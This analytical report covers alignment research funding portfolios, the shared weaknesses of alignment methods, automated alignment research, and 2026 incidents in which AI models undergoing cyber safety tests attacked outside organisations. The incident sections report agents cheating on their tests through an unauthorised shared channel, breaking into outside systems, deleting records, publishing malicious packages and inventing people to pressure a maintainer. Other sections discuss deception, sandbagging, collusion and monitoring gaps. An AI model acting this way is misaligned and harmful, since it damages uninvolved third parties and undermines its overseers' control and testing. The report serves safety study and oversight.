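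Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest. They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but the amount they can give away still rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

Donors could reduce both problems by selling some of their shares when they are free to and putting the money into more varied investments. They would miss any later rise in the share price, but their grantees would be safer from a crash and freer to criticise the companies. Grants that cover several years in advance would also help. Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to expand to prepare for the new donations, though it admits that it doesn't know how much money will arrive or when. If little arrives, Coefficient will have to either support the larger organisations itself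 or let some of them shrink.

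## Alignment research as a portfolio

A funder with plenty of money for alignment research still has to choose among approaches that rest on different guesses about future AI. Since at least 2017, researchers have recommended backing several at once. A UK government institute recently divided a fund among about 60 small projects, while Coefficient Giving gave several times as much to one organisation, Resolution, which runs a portfolio of its own. Spreading the money helps only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason and somebody can tell which have failed. Both conditions are harder to meet in alignment research than they were for vaccines.

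### Covering different assumptions

*Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) proposed that research teams work from different assumptions about the most advanced AI systems of the future, since nobody knew what those systems would look like. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but the chance that at least one team was right would be higher.

Researchers disagreed on an important question, how closely future systems would resemble current ones. Those who expected a close resemblance could experiment on existing systems, because the faults they found would probably recur in later ones. Others could try to derive safety from first principles or look for different designs. They also disagreed about whether to write down what an AI system should value or have it learn from human feedback, and whether to build it as one unit or from separate parts that check one another.

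In a portfolio, a project's value depends on what the other projects assume. Krakovna considered the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quite useful because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also mentioned the idea of awarding grants by lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check, which could keep reviewers' shared tastes from narrowing the range of funded research.

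In 2023, Anthropic described a portfolio based on how hard alignment might be. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the company's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". In the easy case, existing methods such as training on human feedback would be almost enough. In the intermediate case, avoiding a catastrophe would take a large scientific effort. In the very hard case, nothing would work, and the most useful research would be evidence strong enough to persuade the world not to build advanced AI systems. Failed attempts to align a system would then count as successful research if they showed why alignment failed.

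Some of the uncertainty of 2017 has gone. All the leading general-purpose systems are now neural networks that developers train in broadly the same way, as Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, so experiments on current systems look like a better bet than they did. Researchers may have moved too far towards such experiments. Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely experimental. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a field in which most efforts study either how a model behaves or its inner workings, but not both.

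Resolution's founders think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. That would leave little time to try one approach, see it fail and begin another.

### Sixty small grants and one large one

The Alignment Project is a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. The fund's backers include other governments, charities and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and totalled just over £27 million, an average of about £450,000.

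The projects vary widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the result of training a model easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system that explains the world without acting in it.

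UK AISI argues that no single discipline will solve alignment, which is a good reason to fund many disciplines when nobody knows where an answer will come from. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* explains the company's $7.5 million contribution partly as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies. Small grants are also a cheap way to find out which ideas deserve more money, but only if somebody follows them up. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round of grants for that summer. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Projects that did well in the first round may therefore have to look elsewhere for money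 to expand.

Resolution began in June 2026 as Sequent. Three of its founders came from UK AISI, whose alignment team had run the Alignment Project. Others came from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how neural networks develop. Within weeks, Coefficient Giving had promised Resolution $160 million, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, that is more than four times the first round of the Alignment Project.

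The organisation describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". Its founders give several reasons for putting those bets under one roof:

- Half-finished ideas can complete one another. In theory, two AI systems that debate in front of a judge may do best by being honest, but ordinary training might never lead them to that strategy. Researchers who study how networks learn could find out whether it does.
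- Ideas travel faster within one building. If separate groups compare notes every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they will do so only six times.
- AI companies may share their most advanced models only with organisations that have strong security, which is expensive for a small group.
- Large amounts of automated research need a lot of computing power, and the founders expect one large organisation to raise that money more easily than many small ones.

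They add that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. This supports the earlier argument for concentration, that some work is worth little until it reaches a certain size. Resolution also tries to keep some benefits of breadth by giving several research directors wide freedom over what they study and whom they hire.

Resolution's projects still share a chief scientist, a reputation and, for now, a single funder, so one bad decision could damage all of them. Resolution could also weaken projects elsewhere. It admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may recruit people who would otherwise have founded their own groups. By August it had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, and it aims for between 40 and 80 within two years. The grant includes a small budget for outside research, which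 may partly offset the harm to other projects.

The two portfolios are less independent than they look, because people from the institute that selected the 60 projects now help to run Resolution. If they have misjudged what makes alignment research promising, both portfolios will suffer. A third funder who wanted to add variety would do well to look at the proposals they rejected.

### What the conditional money depends on

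Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". This is a staged commitment, since about a third of the money is conditional on evidence that Resolution can use it.

The conditions protect Coefficient from paying for staff who never arrive and computers that sit idle. They protect it much less from a mistaken idea, because an organisation can hire excellent people and use all its computing power to pursue one. Suppose the first $108 million has a 40% chance of revealing that the research can't work. Coefficient would save about $21 million on average if the remaining money depended on research results, but it saves nothing if the money depends only on hiring and computing and both go well.

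A condition based on results would be difficult to write. Resolution would consider it useful to show convincingly that alignment is very hard, so a lack of solutions would not prove that it had failed. Theoretical work can also look unproductive for years. The next stage may be a stricter test, because the founders hope to raise at least ten times as much if they can show that partly automated research works. Donors could then ask for evidence about the research itself, though the organisation would also be larger and harder to close.

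### Seven methods and what defeats them

Sixty projects in a dozen disciplines could still depend on a single assumption. Dung and Mai examined this problem for methods that developers might use together to protect one system. Suppose ten such methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

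Dung and Mai compared seven methods:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant and not its mistakes.
- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
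- *Representation engineering*: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. This is LawZero's project.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, then trains a better system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

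They then listed seven conditions that could defeat many methods at once:

- *Cost*: the method makes AI so expensive or so much less capable that developers refuse to use it.
- *Capability*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate to defeat a method that uses one to check another.
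- *Spillover*: training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- *Checking*: judging whether work is good turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- *Generalisation*: a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their judgements. "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the method.

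| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
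| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

They reached these answers by argument, supported by published experiments where there were any. For example, they judged that extreme capability could defeat human feedback, because people cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own abilities. They judged that collusion could not defeat it, because no second AI system takes part in the rating.

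The three cheapest methods to use (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) have almost the same weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer, but developers may be unwilling to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that public programmes could fund such work because they face less commercial pressure. The Alignment Project's support for LawZero fits that suggestion. Dung and Mai also argue that a method can deserve priority even if it is more likely to fail than the alternatives, as long as it fails under different conditions.

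### A worked pair: debate and representation engineering

Suppose each condition has an independent 10% chance of arising and always defeats the methods marked "Yes". Leaving cost aside, debate is vulnerable to five conditions, so its chance of failing is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Representation engineering is vulnerable to two, so its chance of failing is 19%.

Generalisation is the only condition that defeats both methods. They also both fail if deception defeats representation engineering while one of debate's other four weaknesses defeats debate. The chance of losing both is therefore

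0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 13%.

Adding representation engineering to debate cuts the chance of failure from 41% to 13%. A developer who wrongly treated the two methods as independent would multiply their separate chances of failure, 41% and 19%, and expect about 8%.

Now suppose a developer starts with human feedback and adds weak-to-strong training. Human feedback also has a 41% chance of failing. Every condition that makes it fail also makes weak-to-strong training fail, so the chance that both fail is still 41% and the second method adds no protection.

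The figures are exaggerated because Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure. They also depend on individual entries in a table that is partly a matter of opinion. For representation engineering, Dung and Mai list generalisation as a weakness in their table and detailed analysis, but they write in their discussion that deception is the only one. If deception is the only weakness, the chance of losing both methods in the example falls from 13% to 4%. They also write that deception and collusion might affect iterated amplification, while the table lists "No" for both.

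Counting the entries can also mislead. Scientist AI's only definite "Yes" is for refusal to pay, but that may be the most likely of the seven conditions, and the method offers no protection if nobody uses it. Debate and representation engineering might also be hard to combine, and nobody has yet shown that debate works when built into a leading AI system.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out methods that limit the damage from a badly aligned system, such as monitoring it. Their table is too uncertain to determine how a funder should divide money, but funders can use it to come up with questions. An applicant who proposes a new method could say which of the seven conditions would make it fail, and a reviewer could check whether the same conditions would make other projects in the portfolio fail.

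### When one project's success hinders another

Alignment projects can duplicate each other or fail together. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, argue that a successful project can also set another back, because researchers use the word "alignment" for different aims. Some want AI to reliably do what its users ask. Others want to prevent harm to society, such as bias or misinformation. A third group wants to stop highly capable systems from escaping human control.

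Training a model to invent fewer facts, for example, serves the first two aims. It also makes the model more competent, and a more accurate picture of its own situation could help a badly aligned model hide its intentions or deliberately underperform on a safety test. Similarly, training a model not to write down alarming reasoning makes it look better behaved, but may only teach it to conceal what it intends to do.

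In both cases, the funder would record a success. This differs from a portfolio of shares, where a rise in one company's price does not usually damage the others. It also creates sign uncertainty, because the same result can be good or bad depending on which danger turns out to matter most.

Jha and colleagues discuss the objection that these aims rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some work, such as filtering training data, may advance the second and third aims with little harm to the first. But they have found no published argument that the aims are broadly compatible, and they think people who believe this should provide one.

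That is a fair request, but they bear the burden of proof too. They do not measure how often the conflicts occur, and they list as an open question whether reducing invented facts makes a model better at scheming. A model that invents facts is also a poor assistant for safety researchers. Until someone tests the effect on scheming, a funder has little reason to reject work on accuracy, but does have reason to pay for a check on its side effects.

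### Automated researchers make attempts cheaper

The number of attempts worth making depends partly on the resources each one requires, and AI systems may soon reduce those sharply. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could improve another model's behaviour with little human guidance. They did the work in an Anthropic research fellowship, and the agents used Anthropic's Claude models.

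The experiment covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could already measure. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, looked at the scores and tried again. The agents had to raise scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

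The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not used during the research, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had practised on.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. If the model had started at 60%, the agents would have raised its score to 94% and the human researchers to 68%.

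The agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, but the human researchers had to submit theirs without seeing how well the methods performed. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of many quick attempts than for who had the better ideas. However, the agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas, so a lack of good starting points does not seem to have held them back.

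The paper's later title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

A funder should back more attempts when each one is cheaper. In the earlier example, the funder should back 22 independent long shots, which gives a 90% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the funder should back 44, and the chance rises to 99%.

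The gain is smaller if every attempt comes from the same AI model, because one misunderstanding of the problem could spoil all its proposals. Suppose the chance of this is 30%. Cutting the cost to a tenth still doubles the number of attempts worth making, from 15 to 30, but the chance of a success rises only from 63% to 69%. Beyond 30 attempts, a funder would gain more from one good human researcher, or from another company's model, than from hundreds of extra attempts by the original model.

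Copies of one model tend to think alike. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Claude achieves 97% success rate in automated AI alignment research* reports that nine copies of Claude each began with a different prompt, so that they would not all arrive at the same solution. *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the project, reports that copies given identical prompts converged on the same mediocre ideas. Varying the prompts gives the copies different starting points but probably cannot remove a mistaken belief that they all learned in training.

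### Methods that work until they are needed

Alignment researchers can't test their methods on the systems they worry about most, because those systems do not exist yet. Vaccine researchers, by contrast, can run a trial against the virus they want to prevent. An alignment method may work perfectly on current models and then fail on the first system that can get around it. Human feedback, for instance, works as long as people can judge the answers. If future models produce work that nobody can judge, the method could stop working without any visible change in the ratings.

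Deception makes it even harder to judge whether a method has worked, because a model that pretends to share its developers' aims would try to pass their tests of the method.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes three ways in which a plan to automate alignment research could fail. The AI systems doing the research could sabotage it. They and their human colleagues could find no solution, and everybody would know that the problem remained. Or the research could contain errors that nobody notices but still look convincing, and developers would build the next system wrongly believing they had made it safe. Bowkis and colleagues consider the third danger serious even if the AI systems are honest, because much alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to check.

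A company that trusts a false solution may release a system that it would otherwise have held back, and the harm could be irreversible.

The basic argument for backing many long shots is weaker when tests can't show which methods will keep working on much more capable systems. Suppose a funder supports 20 alignment methods. Two will keep working on those systems, ten work only on current ones, and eight visibly fail. The funder drops the eight and is left with 12 methods that all pass their tests. A developer who picks one of the 12 at random has only a 17% chance of choosing one that will keep working. Funding 40 projects with the same proportions would leave 24 methods that pass, including four that will keep working, so the chance would still be 17%.

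Better tests would help more than extra projects. If a new test exposed five of the ten false successes, the chance of picking a lasting method would rise to 29%. The developer could also use several methods together. Four chosen at random from the original 12 would have a 58% chance of including at least one that lasts. This assumes that the methods don't interfere with one another and that one good method is enough.

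Staged commitment has the same weakness, because a false success passes each stage as easily as a real one and attracts more money each time. The researchers who report failure on the eight projects may be more honest than those who report success. A researcher who wants another grant has little reason to look for conditions in which their method would fail.

One way to expose false successes early is to give a model a known fault and see whether a method removes it. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which a hidden trigger made a model misbehave. Three standard forms of safety training, including one based on human feedback, failed to remove the fault even when used together. Researchers found this shared weakness without having to wait for a dangerous system, though a fault they insert may differ from one that develops naturally.

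Another precaution is to judge a method with tests that work differently from the method itself. Reis and La Cava recommend this because a process that trains and tests a model in similar ways may be "doomed to success". For example, if developers train a model on its answers, they could check it by examining its internal workings. But the check loses much of its value once they start training the model to pass it.

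Resolution wants to use theory as a second filter, so that a method would have to survive experiments and also come with a principled reason to expect it to work on more capable systems. This should remove some false successes, but Resolution does not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe. Its proofs will rest on simplifying assumptions, so a correct proof could still give a false sense of security, as with ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

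*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate research. This is a promising use for attempts that need few resources, because a team can insert errors in advance and count how many the evaluators find. Errors that nobody inserted deliberately are harder to count, especially if the AI systems that check the research have the same blind spots as the systems that produced it.

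Funders could also record the range of systems on which a method has worked and treat any success as provisional outside that range. The agents' methods still worked on models 4.7 times larger than the one they practised on, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about a model 100 times larger, or about one that can recognise when researchers are testing it.

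## AI safety tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Before a new AI model is released, developers and government institutes test whether it could do serious damage, for example by breaking into computer networks. During some of these tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked organisations that had no part in the testing, and the testers sometimes took months to notice. Most of the known damage looks repairable, but the people affected had never agreed to take the risk.

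### Why testers switch off safeguards

Developers release their models with filters that block dangerous requests. If testers leave the filters on and a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filters stopped it. The difference matters because a criminal might get around the filters, or steal the model and run it without them. Testers therefore often switch the filters off. Some also give the model access to the internet, because a human attacker would have it.

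Both steps make a test more realistic, but each removes a protection for outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber tests are also unusually likely to produce harmful behaviour, because they favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles. Testers run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will eventually appear.

One common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the tester gives the model a fictional story, a target computer and a secret to find on it. The model works as an agent, taking many steps without a person directing each one. In the 2026 incidents, agents trying to complete such tasks ended up on computers belonging to someone else.

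### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running cyber tests on several of its models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet and compromised OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

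OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, a short time for an attack this large. According to the same report (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) had used an unauthorised shared channel. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

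A Hugging Face employee who analysed the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. This is somewhat reassuring about the agent's aims, but Hugging Face still had to respond to an intrusion.

OpenAI realised late that its own models were the attackers. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned they were already invalid. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, two weeks after the start of the period it later investigated.

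OpenAI could have acted sooner, since the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the Hugging Face breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that its agents had entered other outside systems. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure comes from a broad review of its models' activity, so it does not show how many organisations the safety tests harmed.

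### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told the model, a version of Claude, that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic describes what the models did:

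- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked this company.
- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. Its restraint may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same test.
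- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first treated these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now blames the models' reasoning as well. Mythos 5 had strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

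The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident then known dated from April and that the company started looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. This criticism looks stronger now, since the January incident went undetected for more than six months.

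Anthropic has notified everyone affected. The owners of the affected systems can replace stolen passwords and remove malicious software, but they can restore deleted records only from a backup. The copied user data is less of a concern if the test environment held the only copy and Anthropic destroyed it. A similar accident involving medical records or an industrial control system could do irreversible harm.

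### The UK institute's 122 runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an accident of its own in late July. It was trying out seven models on two simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Subtracting the other models' runs from the totals gives this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
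|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

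Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

The 8% figure shows that such behaviour was not a fluke under these conditions. It is weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because customers get them with the filters on. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep their attacks off the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going beyond its task, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions too.

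Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly 1 in 24,000, though many of those runs may never have had a working connection. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the test conditions, so no single figure is the model's "true" rate.

### The rule of three

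The five other models in AISI's test had a clean record, but a clean record can be luck. As in the earlier arithmetic, n independent runs, each with a chance p of an incident, all finish without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

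p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three in statistics, if n independent runs produce no incident, the tester can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 3/n.

For the 44 clean runs, the limit is about 7%, more than twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results don't show that the other five models are safer. The 7% limit applies only to the five models on average, and one of them could exceed it.

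A tester needs about 3,000 runs without an incident to show that an incident rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one incident occurs, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total.

An incident rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be too high for a developer that runs 100,000 tests, because it should expect 100 incidents. To keep the chance of any incident in the whole series to 1% or less, the developer would need a rate below 1 in 10 million per run, and showing that would take about 30 million clean runs. No developer could demonstrate this by running dangerous tests and counting accidents, so developers need barriers that limit the harm even when the model misbehaves.

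### Why runs may not be independent

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but agents can affect one another. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI were even less independent.

Runs can also fail in the same way when their agents have no contact with each other. The four runs that attacked the same real company shared a model, a fictional target with an unlucky name and a configuration mistake. When runs share flaws like these, repeating the test mostly reproduces the same failure.

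Suppose a tester completes 3,000 clean runs by running 30 tasks 100 times each. If a given task either always triggers harmful behaviour or never does, the tester has made only 30 observations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10% of tasks instead of 0.1% of runs. The tester would learn more from a wider variety of tasks than from further repetitions.

A clean record with earlier models is also much weaker evidence that tests of a new model will be safe. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

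### What the companies changed

After the July disclosures, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. Reuters reports that the outside tests were on hold for "several weeks" and had resumed by 31 August. Under new rules for these organisations, the test environment must have no internet access by default, and the organisation must check this before every test. It must also confirm that the task has a solution, tell the model what it may and may not do, and monitor the run live so that a person can intervene.

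The rule about wording improves tests with little effort. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the model turns out to have access, the first is still a clear instruction, but the second is false and the model may doubt everything else it has been told.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the attacks.

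OpenAI's pauses were broader. In August it stopped for two weeks all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Many other jobs also had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

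In September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood disclosed that they had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

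By 18 November, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access and to monitor all internal model use that involves tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow the release of new models. The company was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, one of its newest models.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, between the second pause and the return to training, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally *safety cases*, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already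 suggested that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough.

A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, so it is useful when nobody can complete 30 million clean runs. A developer might argue that training has made attacks rare, that the sandbox would contain most of them, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The argument is weak if one fault can defeat several of these protections.

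Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

OpenAI's guidelines contain several checks on wishful thinking, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This stopping rule works even when the people in charge are busy or reluctant to stop.

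Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, however, whereas under the new American policy on pathogens, independent reviewers assess uncertain experiments before they are funded. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November the company said it had introduced them. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI has since called for all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. The proposal does not set the first level or specify what a developer must do to pass it.

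### Safety tests and training runs need separate budgets

OpenAI's September proposal concerns training, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposed guidelines also do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company.

A safety test and an ordinary training run can put outsiders in similar danger, but they bring different benefits. The test may reveal a danger in time for someone to act on it. Training mainly produces a more capable model, which benefits the developer and its customers and may add to the danger. A developer should therefore weigh a test accident against what the test can reveal, and a training accident against the value of the model. If tests and training shared one risk budget, a training accident could use up the risk allowed for safety work, or the developer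 could excuse the accident as part of making AI safe.

Tests with a separate risk budget still need protection as strong as other work receives. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, training runs and internal use of its models. Anthropic likewise admits that its efforts to improve security before July had overlooked tests, especially those run by outsiders. At both companies, fewer people were monitoring the tests, even though the models involved had reduced safeguards.

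Faults in training can cause accidents in tests. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model became willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations to complete a task, but the company's ordinary models did not go as far. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Fixing such problems belongs in the training budget, but it also makes later tests safer.

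### The cost of stopping tests

Stopping a test prevents accidents but leaves a danger unmeasured. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not shown that its models would behave this badly. It now has a test that imitates the Mythos 5 incident. In that test, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. That is better than 80% but still too high, and Anthropic would not know either figure without the test.

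The harm done by pausing tests depends largely on what happens to the model in the meantime. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability that would do 100 units of harm if the developer released it unaware. Tests would reveal the ability 80% of the time, so they would prevent 8 units of harm on average. If the tests have a 10% chance of an accident that does 5 units of harm, they would cause 0.5 units on average, so releasing the model untested to avoid that accident would be a serious mistake.

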